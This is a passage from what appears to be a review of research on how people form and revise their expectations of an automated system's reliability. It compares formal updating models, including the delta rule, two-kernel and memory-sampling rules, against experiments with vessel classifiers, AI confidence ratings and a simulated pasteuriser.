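However, these drivers had little need of the message, because they could see the junction for themselves and made the right choice on 98% of trips. They followed the advice 52%, 76% and 100% of the time, almost exactly as often as it was right. Wording may matter more when people can't easily judge the advice. In a medical task, people were less inclined to follow an AI's incorrect recommendations when they saw its record as a percentage risk of error rather than as percentage accuracy. Mentioning errors may also prompt people to look for them without changing how many they expect. To test this, researchers would need to measure expectation as well as behaviour.

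### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

When operators hear nothing about a system, they may fall back on beliefs about machines in general. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues argued that many people hold a "perfect automation schema", a belief that machines perform at or near perfection. In experiments they published in 2002, almost 275 students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an aid that the researchers described as either a machine or another person. The students favoured the machine in questionnaires, but in practice they were more likely to ignore good advice from the machine than from the person.

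Dzindolet and colleagues used the schema to explain this mismatch. People expect a person to make mistakes, so they learn little from a human error. A machine's error contradicts what they expected, so they notice it, remember it and judge the machine harshly. Further experiments the group published in 2003 fit this account. Students at first considered an automated aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

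Mayer and colleagues' students gave a high figure, 89%, for automation in general, but fewer than half had a specific system in mind, and those who did were thinking of things like cash machines, which rarely go wrong. Expectations of less familiar technology were lower. In the tractor study, students who had heard the standard instructions expected the detector to catch 77% of obstacles. A single unfavourable paragraph lowered expectations of the warehouse system to 72%, so if people have such a schema, it is easily overridden. Some users now begin with doubts, like the students quoted earlier who called AI terrible at maths.

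The most serious problem for the theory is that it combines two beliefs that need not go together. In 2015, Stephanie Merritt and colleagues published a questionnaire that measured high expectations of automation separately from all-or-none thinking, the belief that a system either works or does not, so that a single error shows it to be faulty. People's scores on the two scales were only weakly related. All-or-none thinking predicted how much their trust fell after an aid made errors, and high expectations did not. Someone who expects 95% reliability can take an error calmly, because 95% allows for errors, while someone who expects far less can still treat the first error as proof that the system is broken. High first expectations seem common, at least for familiar kinds of machine, but they may not be why people react so strongly to errors.

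### Disposition and experience

People who hear the same description of a system expect different things from it, partly because they differ in dispositional trust, their general tendency to trust machines. Researchers measure this tendency before people use the system. A 2015 review by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir distinguishes it from situational trust, which depends on circumstances such as workload, and from learned trust, which comes from what a person knows about the system or has seen it do.

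Merritt and Ilgen tested the distinction between a disposition to trust and a judgment of a particular aid in 2008, with 255 students who searched X-ray images of luggage using an automated aid. The students answered the same six questions about trust before and after using the aid. The two sets of answers related differently to other measures, such as personality, which suggests that the questions measured the disposition at first and the judgment later. Students also perceived identical aids differently, and these perceptions explained much of the variation in trust that the aids' actual properties did not. However, a trusting person may expect as many errors as anyone else and mind them less.

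Age may have a similar influence. In the warehouse study, older adults depended on the system more than younger adults did, and the descriptions affected them less. But the older adults also had more time and earned more points for each barcode, so a difference in attitude may not explain these results.

Experience with other systems can mislead people when the resemblance is superficial. *Warning*, a paper on robot design, argues that people with little experience of robots judge them by appearance and by loosely related sources such as films. They may assume, for instance, that a human-shaped robot can hold a conversation. Comments from other users can also shape a first expectation. So can experience with the same assistant on a different task, as in the study by Biswas and colleagues.

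Even experience with the same system can mislead operators if the system changes. In a 1997 experiment that Mayer and colleagues describe, Sheryl Chappell had some people work with a flawless version of an automated system. The next day, they and a group of newcomers used a version that was 90% reliable. Fewer of the experienced people than the newcomers detected its first failures. The experienced people had good evidence for their high expectation, but only from the earlier version.

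### Description and experience

Research on gambling suggests that people may form different expectations when they read that a system is 95% reliable than when they watch it get 95% of its answers right. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people a choice between a guaranteed win of 3 and an 80% chance of winning 4. When people read the odds, 36% took the gamble. When they learned the odds by pressing buttons and seeing what came up, 88% did. People tend to give too much weight to unlikely outcomes they read about and too little to those they learn about from experience. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

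Small samples are part of the reason first expectations can be inaccurate. If a classifier is 95% reliable, about 60% of operators will see no errors in their first ten labels, so it will look perfect to them. The other 40% will see at least one error, so it will look 90% reliable at best. The problem is smaller for the 75% reliable automation in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiments, where only about 6% of operators would see no errors in ten outputs.

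A browser can state how reliable its security warnings are, but users see few warnings, so they have little experience to judge by. Chen, Xiong and colleagues point out in a 2016 conference abstract, *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, that most research on automation reliability has let people learn it from experience. They describe an experiment on warnings about phishing (fake messages or websites that steal information) in which some people learn the warnings' reliability from a description and others learn it by using them. The experiment compares the two groups' trust in the warnings, how often they heed them and how good their decisions are.

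If the gambling results carry over, people who read that 5% of warnings are false would worry about false warnings too much, and people who learned from experience would worry too little. But unlike a gambler who sees the outcome right after pressing a button, someone who heeds a phishing warning may never find out whether the message was fake. Operators also often get a description before they gain experience. Barg-Walkow and Rogers tested this sequence and found that experience corrected the description in only one direction.

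Other research has compared a true description with none at all. Li and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Wang and colleagues as evidence that people are not very sensitive to a system's reliability unless they have an accurate description or feedback. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), a study of an aid for finding underwater mines, reviews earlier experiments and concludes that operators without information developed unrealistic expectations, while those who knew the system's reliability relied on it more appropriately. This is compatible with Barg-Walkow and Rogers's finding that a false figure barely changed use, because all of their participants had some figure and so at least knew that the automation would make errors.

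### What an honest statement of reliability can do

An honest reliability figure can give operators a roughly accurate expectation from the start, since people tend to believe the figure they hear. This matters most when errors are rare or hard to see, because operators then learn slowly from experience. It can also lessen the effect of errors on reliance. Mayer and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu, in which pilots who knew that the automation was imperfect reduced their reliance less after its errors than pilots who did not know.

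Barg-Walkow and Rogers's results suggest that understating reliability to keep operators careful would leave them with a lasting low opinion of the system without making them much more careful. Overstating it looks less harmful in their data because operators corrected their expectations within a day. But a day can be too long if one unchecked error could cause an accident. In the warehouse study, younger adults checked less in the first 20 minutes when they had heard that the system would make no errors.

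A figure given honestly may also be out of date, or may come from easier conditions than the operator's, as the 85% figure in *Deciding Fast and Slow* did. Anyone who states a figure should therefore specify which conditions and outputs it covers. For an alarm, they should give the chance that a warning is genuine separately from the chance that a silence is safe, particularly because participants in the warehouse study learned so little on their own about silences.

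Separate figures for cargo vessels and small boats would also help the ship-checker more than a single percentage, because they show where to look. Research with robots supports giving this detail. People who knew what affected a robot's reliability relied on it more when it performed well and less when it performed badly.

A system can report its confidence in each recommendation, but that doesn't always help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people managed simulated unmanned vehicles with an automated adviser. Information about its confidence did not make them better at deciding when to accept its advice. Some earlier experiments with graded alarms, which indicate how likely a problem is, did find a benefit. In those experiments people had another task to do at the same time, so they may have had less opportunity to check the advice and more reason to use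 the system's estimate.

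## Models of how expectations are updated

Each output gives an operator a reason to raise or lower their initial expectation, and psychologists have proposed several rules for how far people move it. The rules differ mainly in how much weight the latest output gets relative to the earlier record, and in whether people adjust a little every time or rarely and by a lot. These differences matter most when reliability changes, because an operator who isn't swayed by a short run of chance errors will also be slow to notice a real fault.

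To compare the rules, suppose the ship-checker expects the classifier to be right 90% of the time and then sees five labels: correct, correct, wrong, wrong, correct.

### Counting successes and failures

The tally described earlier is the simplest Bayesian rule. In its formal version, the operator's belief is a beta distribution, a curve that gives the plausibility of every reliability from 0 to 1. The imagined successes and failures are its two parameters, *p* and *q*, and the expectation is its mean:

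*r* = (*p* + correct labels) / (*p* + *q* + all labels)

A prior equivalent to 9 correct labels and 1 wrong one gives the starting value of 0.90. After three more correct labels and two more wrong ones, the expectation is 12/15, or 0.80, regardless of the order of the labels.

Under this rule, each label closes part of the gap between the expectation and the outcome, and that part shrinks with every label. Here the first label closes 1/11 of the gap, the fifth 1/15 and the hundredth 1/110. This is ideal if reliability never changes, because a long record should outweigh one more label, but it makes the expectation slow to reflect a breakdown. If the classifier got 180 of its first 200 labels right and then 20 wrong in a row, the operator's expectation would fall only from 0.90 to 0.82.

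In their 2018 conference paper *Automation reliability and trust*, Wang, Zhang and Yang fitted this rule to people's judgements of reliability. The rule described some participants reasonably well, but Strickland, Farrell and colleagues point out in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) that others changed their judgements faster than it allows.

### The delta rule

The delta rule drops the tally and keeps only the current expectation. After each label, the operator moves it by a fixed fraction of the prediction error:

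*r*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁ + α(*x*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁)

Here *r*ₜ is the expectation after label *t*, *x*ₜ is 1 if that label was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.2, the two correct labels raise the expectation from 0.90 to 0.936. The first wrong label produces a prediction error of −0.936. A fifth of that is about −0.19, so the expectation drops to 0.749, and it ends at 0.68 after the last label.

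Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment equation becomes the delta rule when people are estimating a quantity and give every piece of evidence the same weight when it arrives. Their expectation is then an average in which older labels count for progressively less, so the delta rule always produces a recency effect. The latest label counts for 20%, the one before it for 16% and the one before that for 12.8%. The starting expectation still counts for 33% after five labels but for only about 1% after twenty.

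A fixed learning rate also forces a choice between speed and steadiness. An operator with a learning rate of 0.2 notices a fault quickly, but their expectation keeps fluctuating around 75%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, even if the classifier stays exactly 75% reliable. A learning rate of 0.05 halves the fluctuation, but the operator then needs about 14 labels, instead of 3 or 4, to get halfway to a new reliability level.

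### A slow and a fast learner

The two-kernel delta rule avoids this choice by running one delta rule with a low learning rate and another with a high one at the same time. The kernels are the two patterns of weights on past outcomes. The operator normally uses the slow estimate. When the fast estimate differs from it by more than a threshold, *T*, something has probably changed, so the operator uses the fast estimate until the two converge again.

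The table shows the results of applying three rules to the five labels: the counting rule, a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2, and a two-kernel rule with rates of 0.05 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.2.

| Label | Counting | Delta rule | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Two-kernel expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |
| 1. Correct | 0.909 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.940 | 0.035 | 0.905 |
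| 2. Correct | 0.917 | 0.936 | 0.910 | 0.964 | 0.054 | 0.910 |
| 3. Wrong | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.864 | 0.578 | 0.286 | 0.578 |
| 4. Wrong | 0.786 | 0.599 | 0.821 | 0.347 | 0.474 | 0.347 |
| 5. Correct | 0.800 | 0.679 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.222 | 0.608 |

The first wrong label widens the gap beyond 0.2, and the expectation immediately falls by a third of the scale. After the fifth label the gap is still just above the threshold, so the operator reports 0.61. One more correct label would shrink the gap to 0.07, and the expectation would rise to 0.84 as the operator returned to the slow estimate. An operator who follows this rule can therefore lose confidence sharply after two errors and, two correct labels later, rate the classifier almost as highly as before.

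### Sampling from memory

People may not keep a running estimate of reliability, but instead recall something the automation did when they need one. In *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017) had people choose repeatedly among options that paid rewards. A model that drew on memories of individual outcomes predicted the choices better than a standard incremental rule. In another experiment, they reminded participants in passing of one earlier decision, and the outcome of that decision strongly influenced the next choice. If people judge reliability the same way, a chance reminder of one old failure could briefly lower an operator's expectation, which no delta rule would predict.

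Strickland and colleagues tested three versions of this idea. In one, the operator recalls either a single past label or the starting belief, with probabilities equal to the delta rule's weights, so recent labels are more likely to be recalled. With a rate of 0.2, the operator in the example would have a 38% chance of recalling a correct label and answering 100%, a 29% chance of recalling a wrong one and answering 0%, and a 33% chance of falling back on 90%. The average answer is 68%, the same as under the delta rule. The two models differ only in the scatter of individual answers, and even that difference disappears if people recall many labels at once and average them.

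In another version, the operator bases the expectation on either the latest label alone or the average of all labels so far. In the final version, contingent sampling, the operator looks for a pattern. The latest label in the example was correct, so the operator considers what followed earlier correct labels. One was followed by a correct label and one by a wrong label, so the expectation is 50%.

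Memory and incremental learning are hard to tell apart in other data too. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) examined people who chose among four options for points. The best model appeared to update the value of the chosen option incrementally, but it still fit the data well when the researchers simplified it to replace the old value with the latest reward. This simplified update is both a delta rule with a learning rate of 1 and a memory of the last reward from that option.

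A memory model can also simulate the decision to rely on automation. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) simulated people who searched images in a drone interface and could call on an automated assistant. They used ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking, to generate decisions from stored instances of past experience. These decisions matched people's reliance well, and the model's internal estimate of reliability mirrored their ratings.

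### Changing only what looks wrong

In 2014, Charles Gallistel and colleagues proposed a rule, named after the saying "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", to explain why people in their experiments left an estimate alone for long stretches and then changed it abruptly. In a talk listed by Rutgers University's cognitive science centre (RuCCS, 2013), Gallistel described people who estimated the proportion of green balls in an urn while someone secretly swapped the urn from time to time. Contrary to existing theories, they did not update their estimates after every ball.

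An operator who follows this rule begins by checking whether the current expectation, *r*, still fits the evidence. If a proportion *f* of the last *n* labels was correct, the evidence against *r* is

*E* = *n*[*f* ln(*f*/*r*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *f*)/(1 − *r*))]

which grows with the mismatch and with the number of labels. As long as *E* stays below a threshold, the expectation does not move at all. When *E* crosses it, the operator asks whether the reliability has changed. If a Bayesian test favours a change, they mark the point where it probably happened and estimate reliability only from labels after that point. Otherwise they reconsider the last change they marked, and may decide that it never happened.

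*E* is 0.11, 0.21 and 0.60 after the first three labels, and 2.04 after the fourth, which is the second wrong one. With a threshold of 2, the operator would keep expecting 0.90 until the fourth label. If they then concluded that the classifier had not changed and that their estimate had been too high, they would recount all four labels and arrive at 0.79. The fifth label would not change this estimate.

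### Watching a classifier's reliability change

To find out which rule people follow, researchers need to track how expectations change after every output. Jack Hutchinson and colleagues did this in three experiments published in 2022. *The perception of automation reliability and acceptance of automated advice* reports one, and *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports the other two.

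The participants were 260 students at the University of Western Australia. They classified vessels on a map of the sea into six types, using a set of rules, and said how confident they were. An automated aid then recommended a type, which they could accept or reject. Afterwards they saw the correct type and moved a slider to answer "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" They did this for 120 vessels in one experiment and 160 in the others.

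The aid's reliability shifted without warning in seven of the eight conditions. In one, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels, and in another it dropped from 90% to 30% for 40 vessels and then recovered. Participants heard nothing about reliability beforehand, except in the third experiment, where the researchers told them the aid had been 90% reliable in the past.

On average, people's expectations followed the true reliability but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. A period of low reliability kept expectations lower even after the aid had recovered. Expectations were also much higher just after a correct recommendation than just after a wrong one. Hogarth and Einhorn's theory predicts a drift towards primacy in a series this long, so these results count against it, at least for people who state an expectation after every output.

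Participants who showed the recency effect by raising their expectation after a correct recommendation were moving it in the wrong direction for the next vessel, because the researchers had fixed the number of correct recommendations in each block of eight or ten vessels. In a block of eight with six correct, a correct recommendation was followed by another correct one 71% of the time, while a wrong one was followed by a correct one 86% of the time. Participants could hardly have known this, and over longer stretches recent labels did carry information about whether the reliability had shifted.

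People's reliance on the aid was only loosely related to how reliable they expected it to be. They accepted more advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classification, which fits Lee and Moray's findings on trust and self-confidence. But after a period of low reliability, how often they accepted the aid's advice matched their opinion of it less closely.

### Which rule fits best

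Strickland and colleagues fitted the rules to the judgements of 240 of these participants. They left out 20 others who seemed not to be engaging with the question, such as those who left the slider at its default of 50% more than half the time. For each person and each rule, they found the settings that best reproduced that person's series of judgements, allowing for random noise in each answer.

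A rule with more adjustable settings can fit almost anything a little better, so they compared the rules by the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of settings, *n* is the number of judgements and *L* is the probability of those judgements under the fitted rule. Lower scores are better. For someone who made 160 judgements, each extra setting adds about 5 points to the score. The two-kernel rule has two more settings than the plain delta rule, so its penalty is about 10 points larger.

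The two-kernel rule still had the lowest total in seven of the eight conditions, where it beat the plain delta rule by 87 to 449 points. Recency-weighted memory sampling had the lowest total in the remaining condition, which alternated between 55% and 95% reliability, starting at 55%. That result depended heavily on one participant whose answers were unusual, and without that person the two-kernel rule had the lowest total there too.

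The plain delta rule failed because a learning rate high enough to reproduce the effect of the latest label made expectations follow the long-run reliability too closely, while a lower rate made the latest label matter too little. People seem to react sharply to what just happened but slowly to the overall record.

The average fitted slow rates were between 0.01 and 0.04, and the average fast rates between 0.11 and 0.44. In the condition that began at 95% reliability, the averages were a starting expectation of 0.74, rates of 0.03 and 0.35, and a threshold of 0.30. Someone with these settings whose first two labels were wrong would lower their expectation from 74% to 72% after the first, and to 31% after the second. The slow rate also accounts for the lag. At a rate of 0.03, a person closes about 70% of the gap between their expectation and a new level of reliability over 40 vessels, and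 at 0.01 only about a third.

Contingent sampling did badly because successes did not tend to follow successes in the real sequence, so an operator who looked for such patterns would not have shown the recency effect that people did. The counting rule also did badly, even in the one condition with constant 75% reliability, where counting is the right way to learn. There it scored 1,122 points behind the best-scoring model, slightly worse than a model in which people learned nothing, which was 981 points behind.

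People's updating could still be rational, because nobody told the participants that the aid's reliability was fixed. A Bayesian operator who thought it might change would update much more like a delta-rule learner.

### Differences between people

The rule that best fits a group may not describe most of its members. For 83% of the participants, one of the rules clearly fitted better than the others, and the table gives the percentage of those people best fitted by each rule. In the table, memory sampling combines the two versions of that rule that favour recent labels.

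| Condition (true reliability) | Two-kernel | Delta | Memory sampling | If it ain't broke | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 75% | 42 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| 60%, then 75% | 37 | 15 | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| 95%, 55%, 95%, 55% | 37 | 11 | 7 | 37 | 7 |
| 55%, 95%, 55%, 95% | 22 | 17 | 30 | 13 | 17 |
| 75% throughout | 26 | 9 | 43 | 4 | 13 |
| 90%, 30%, 90% | 17 | 22 | 26 | 17 | 4 |
| 90%, 50%, 90% | 48 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 26 |
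| 90%, 70%, 90% | 21 | 5 | 16 | 11 | 47 |

The two-kernel rule did not describe a majority of people in any condition. People best fitted by the "if it ain't broke" model barely reacted to the latest label but followed the longer-term changes. Those best fitted by memory sampling reacted strongly to the latest label and showed little other pattern. Strickland and colleagues report that 7% to 47% of people were non-learners, depending on the condition, but their table gives 4% for the condition in which reliability dropped to 30%.

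Non-learners may still have been paying attention. The 47% comes from the condition in which people heard that the aid was 90% reliable. It was 90% reliable for three quarters of the session and 70% reliable for the rest, so someone who said roughly 85% throughout would have been right on average and had little to learn. When reliability fell to 30%, nearly everyone reacted.

Some of the differences between people may also be noise. Strickland and colleagues counted a person as clearly classified if the evidence favoured one rule over the next best by a little over 3 to 1, which is a weak standard for comparing eight models. With about 30 people in each condition, a difference of ten percentage points amounts to two or three participants. The results support the conclusion that people differ, but not that 37% of operators in a given setting will wait until their estimate looks wrong before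 revising it.

### Effort, beliefs and the slider

The slider went back to 50% before every judgement, so repeating the last answer took participants as much work as changing it. In Gallistel and colleagues' experiments, the slider stayed where people had left it, so they could repeat an estimate with a single click. This difference might explain why the two groups of researchers favour different rules.

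*Perception of Probabilities which are Subject to Change*, a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested whether people in earlier studies repeated their estimates because of the default. It gave some people no default and asked them for an estimate every time, but they still repeated the same estimate over long series. The default explained some of the repetition in the earlier studies, but not all of it.

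In *Further perceptions of probability*, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) directly varied the effort needed to change an estimate. Sixty people in Uppsala watched 2,000 draws from a box of red and blue rings and estimated the percentage of blue ones, which rose and fell smoothly. The slider moved with the mouse for half of them, while the other half had to drag it. The researchers also told half of each group that the contents of the box might change. The table gives the average number of draws between changes of estimate and the average distance between the estimates and the true percentage, in percentage points.

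| | Not told of changes | Told of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to move the slider | 8 draws, 28 points off | 5 draws, 26 points off |
| Effortful to move the slider | 40 draws, 31 points off | 10 draws, 16 points off |

A little extra effort made people leave an estimate unchanged for up to five times as long. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people follow the evidence continuously, and that a separate process determines when a change is worth reporting. If so, long flat stretches in the ratings don't prove that the expectation was unchanged.

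People's beliefs about the box also affected their accuracy, which may be the more useful finding for anyone who trains operators. In the effortful condition, people who knew that the contents might change, but not when or how, made roughly half the error of those who did not know. Of the rules that Strickland and colleagues compared, only "if it ain't broke" includes a prior belief about how often reliability changes. A delta rule with fixed rates cannot represent an operator who reads that a software update is due next week and decides in advance to give the old record less weight.

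The slider may also have acted as an anchor in the vessel experiments, pulling answers towards 50%. Expectations of a 95% reliable aid would then look too low even if people had learned its reliability perfectly, and part of the incomplete convergence would come from the response method. When Strickland and colleagues repeated their analysis allowing for systematic distortions of this general kind, the two-kernel rule still ranked first. This supports the ranking of the rules but doesn't show how much of the shortfall in expectations was real.

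The results may also not carry over fully to working operators. The participants were students with one task and at most 160 labels. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may temporarily stop tracking the automation and rely on an earlier judgement. They also suggest that experts with thousands of observations may move closer to "if it ain't broke", since they have little to gain from revising a well-founded estimate unless something notable happens. Most importantly, participants learned the right answer after every label. Most of these rules require knowing whether each output was correct, which a supervisor often doesn't find out.

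### Expectations that depend on cues

In the vessel experiments, the aid's errors did not depend on the type of vessel, so one expectation was enough. Real systems tend to fail in particular circumstances. If the ship-checker keeps a single expectation of 75% with a learning rate of 0.2, an error on a small boat lowers their expectation for the next cargo vessel by 15 points, even though the classifier's accuracy on cargo vessels has not changed. Keeping a separate expectation for each type would solve this, but learning would be slower because each label would update only one expectation.

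In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn the conditions under which an AI fails, which they called its error boundary. These conditions can be simple or complicated, and the AI may always fail under them or fail only sometimes. Both the complexity of the conditions and the consistency of the failures affected how well people and the AI performed together.

Many AI systems state how confident they are in each answer. This helps only if the operator knows how accurate the AI is at each level of stated confidence, and AI systems are often overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to reinterpret an AI's stated confidence. Two hundred people recruited online watched moving dots for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was correct and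 were immediately told whether they were right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could rely only on the stated confidence.

The AI was correct on half of the 50 trials in every group, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed by group. In the standard version, its confidence was usually above 50% when it was correct and below 50% when it was wrong. The overconfident version shifted all the confidence figures upwards, and the underconfident version shifted them downwards. In the reverse version, high confidence was a sign that the AI was wrong.

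| Version | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reverse | 42% | 69% |

Fifty trials were enough to undo a consistent exaggeration almost completely. Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which people translate the stated confidence, *c*, into their own expectation, *v*:

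ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

The expression on each side is the log odds, which is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. The baseline, *b*, raises or lowers every expectation. The sensitivity, *w*, determines how much notice the person takes of the stated confidence, and a negative value means that they read it backwards. Both change after each trial by a version of the delta rule, where *x* is 1 if the AI was correct and 0 if it was wrong:

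*b*ₜ₊₁ = *b*ₜ + α₁(*x*ₜ − *v*ₜ)

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + α₂(*x*ₜ − *v*ₜ) ln(*c*ₜ/(1 − *c*ₜ))

Because of the last factor, an answer given with 50% confidence does not change a person's estimate of sensitivity. A mistake made with 90% confidence lowers the estimate, while a mistake made with 10% confidence raises it, because the low confidence correctly indicated that the answer was likely to be wrong. The model also allows separate learning rates for correct and incorrect answers.

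People began with an average baseline of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69, so they expected the AI to be right 89% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, and 65% of the time when it stated 50%. Suppose the overconfident AI makes a mistake after stating 90% confidence. With the average learning rates for that group's errors (0.46 for the baseline and 0.05 for sensitivity), these expectations fall to 82% and 55%. The mistake lowers expectations at every level of stated confidence, most of all in the middle of the range.

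By the last trial, sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the three easier versions, and the baseline had fallen to −1.9 for the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 for the underconfident one. These changes were in the right direction, but the learning was incomplete. Given how the confidence figures were generated, the ideal sensitivity was about 8, and an ideal observer would have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

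The reverse version was much harder. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of that group as non-learners, compared with under 15% of each of the other groups. Non-learners were those who were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. The learners ended with a sensitivity of −2.15 and the non-learners with 0.01, so the non-learners had more or less stopped using the AI's confidence but had not learned to read it in reverse. Learners also had far higher learning rates for sensitivity (0.50 against 0.015 after the AI's errors), but this is close to restating that they learned, and it doesn't explain why the others did not.

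As in the vessel experiments, participants got immediate feedback. They also could not check answers themselves, though real operators often can. An operator with a second source of information might learn faster how accurate a stated 90% is, or might pay less attention to the figure.

Deepfake detection, in which people judge whether a picture or recording is genuine, is closer to practical work. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave a large online group an AI's advice either while they were deciding or after they had made a first judgement. The advice improved detection whenever it was given. Their computational model suggests that people's willingness to agree with the AI changed during the task, depending on how capable they expected it to be. Strickland and colleagues did not address this link between expectations and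 agreement, because they modelled ratings but not the acceptance of advice.

The content of the advice can be a cue. In the experiment reported in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025), 400 people tried to spot deepfakes with an AI's help. How much they relied on the AI varied with the risk they perceived and the result the AI gave. Perceived risk could have changed how much they relied on the AI without changing how often they expected it to be right.

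## How slowly expectations change

In most of these experiments, people revised their expectations of the automation in the right direction but lagged behind changes in its reliability. Whether they were slow depends on what their rate of revision is compared with.

If a ship classifier's reliability drops from 90% to 75% overnight and the operator still expects 85% at noon, the operator's expectation lags behind the change. Such a gap can grow, as the one between expected and perceived performance did in the unmanned-vehicle missions that Clare studied. But an ideal learner who saw the same labels would lag too, because a drop in reliability only shows up as extra errors, which take time to accumulate. The lag also may not matter for the task if, for example, the operator checks every label anyway.

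These comparisons can give different answers. As the counting rule showed, an operator who believes that reliability is fixed can be very slow to adjust their expectations after a real fault, even if their reasoning is sound.

### Trust in a simulated pasteuriser

In an experiment published in 1992, Lee and Moray measured how operators' trust lagged behind changes in a system. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and could choose between automatic and manual control. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes 60 trials over three days, with participants rating their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. During a fault, the plant deviated from the operator's setting by an average of 15% to 35%.

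Lee and Moray then looked for an equation that would reproduce the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the result with its coefficients:

*T*ₜ = 0.570*T*ₜ₋₁ − 0.740*F*ₜ + 0.296*F*ₜ₋₁ + 0.062*P*ₜ − 0.013*P*ₜ₋₁

*T*ₜ is trust after trial *t*, and *P*ₜ is the plant's performance on that trial, from 0 to 100. *F*ₜ is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (15%) to 4 (35%), and presumably 0 when there was no fault. The full version also has a term for random noise.

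Suppose performance has been steady at 80, which keeps trust at 9.1. In one trial, the largest fault occurs and performance drops to 60, then everything returns to normal. The table also shows what happens if the fault and poor performance continue.

| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| First trial with the fault | 4.9 | 4.9 |
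| 1 trial later | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 trials later | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| 3 trials later | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| Eventually | 9.1 | 2.7 |

A single bad trial lowers expectations by 4.2 points, and they recover about three quarters of that on the next trial. The remaining shortfall shrinks by 43% per trial. If the fault continues, about two thirds of the eventual drop happens immediately and the rest over the next few trials. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise reports that the effects of both transient and continuous faults were spread over several trials.

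So trust had some inertia, but not much. However, each rating covered a whole trial of running the plant, so people had seen much more evidence between ratings than a single label provides.

Adding faults and performance from two or more trials back did not improve the model's fit. Raeth and Reising report Lee and Moray's conclusion that people in this experiment used information from only one trial back. Older faults still have an indirect effect because the previous trust rating already reflects earlier trials, so this finding does not imply that people forgot them.

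The equation describes trust ratings rather than expectations, and it has no ideal learner to compare people with. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that it doesn't explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities, and that it may not apply beyond this experiment.

### Half the Bayesian rate

Researchers need people's expectations as probabilities to compare them with those of an ideal learner. Biswas and colleagues collected such probabilities in their February 2026 study, in which 240 American adults used one simulated AI assistant for three tasks. The assistant's scripted answers were right 30% of the time for grammar checking, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for questions about pictures. Each task had 10 trials, and the tasks came in random order.

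On each of the 7,200 trials, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

How much people should revise their expectations depends on how strong their prior is, so before each task the researchers asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be, and what they would expect if its next answer were right or wrong. Someone who expects 80% accuracy, and would revise that to 82% after a correct answer or 73% after a wrong one, has a prior equivalent to about 10 observations.

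Suppose the AI then gets 5 of its 10 answers right. This person's expectation should fall to (8 + 5) / 20, or 65%. If they make only half that adjustment, they will report 72.5%.

On average, participants changed their expectations about half as much as Bayesian updating would require. The slope relating their actual changes to the Bayesian ones was 0.52, where 1 would be perfectly Bayesian, and it was between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules for selecting the data. Psychologists call this conservatism, a term Ward Edwards used for cautious updating in the 1960s.

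Ten trials per task can't show whether people would eventually have caught up. Someone might count each answer as half an observation, or might make half of every Bayesian adjustment. If half of the AI's answers are correct, these habits give similar results at first and very different ones later:

| Answers seen | Bayesian | Counts each answer as half | Makes half of each adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
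| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 65% | 70% | 72.5% |
| 100 | 53% | 55% | 66% |

Giving evidence half its proper weight only delays learning, but halving every adjustment leaves a permanent error.

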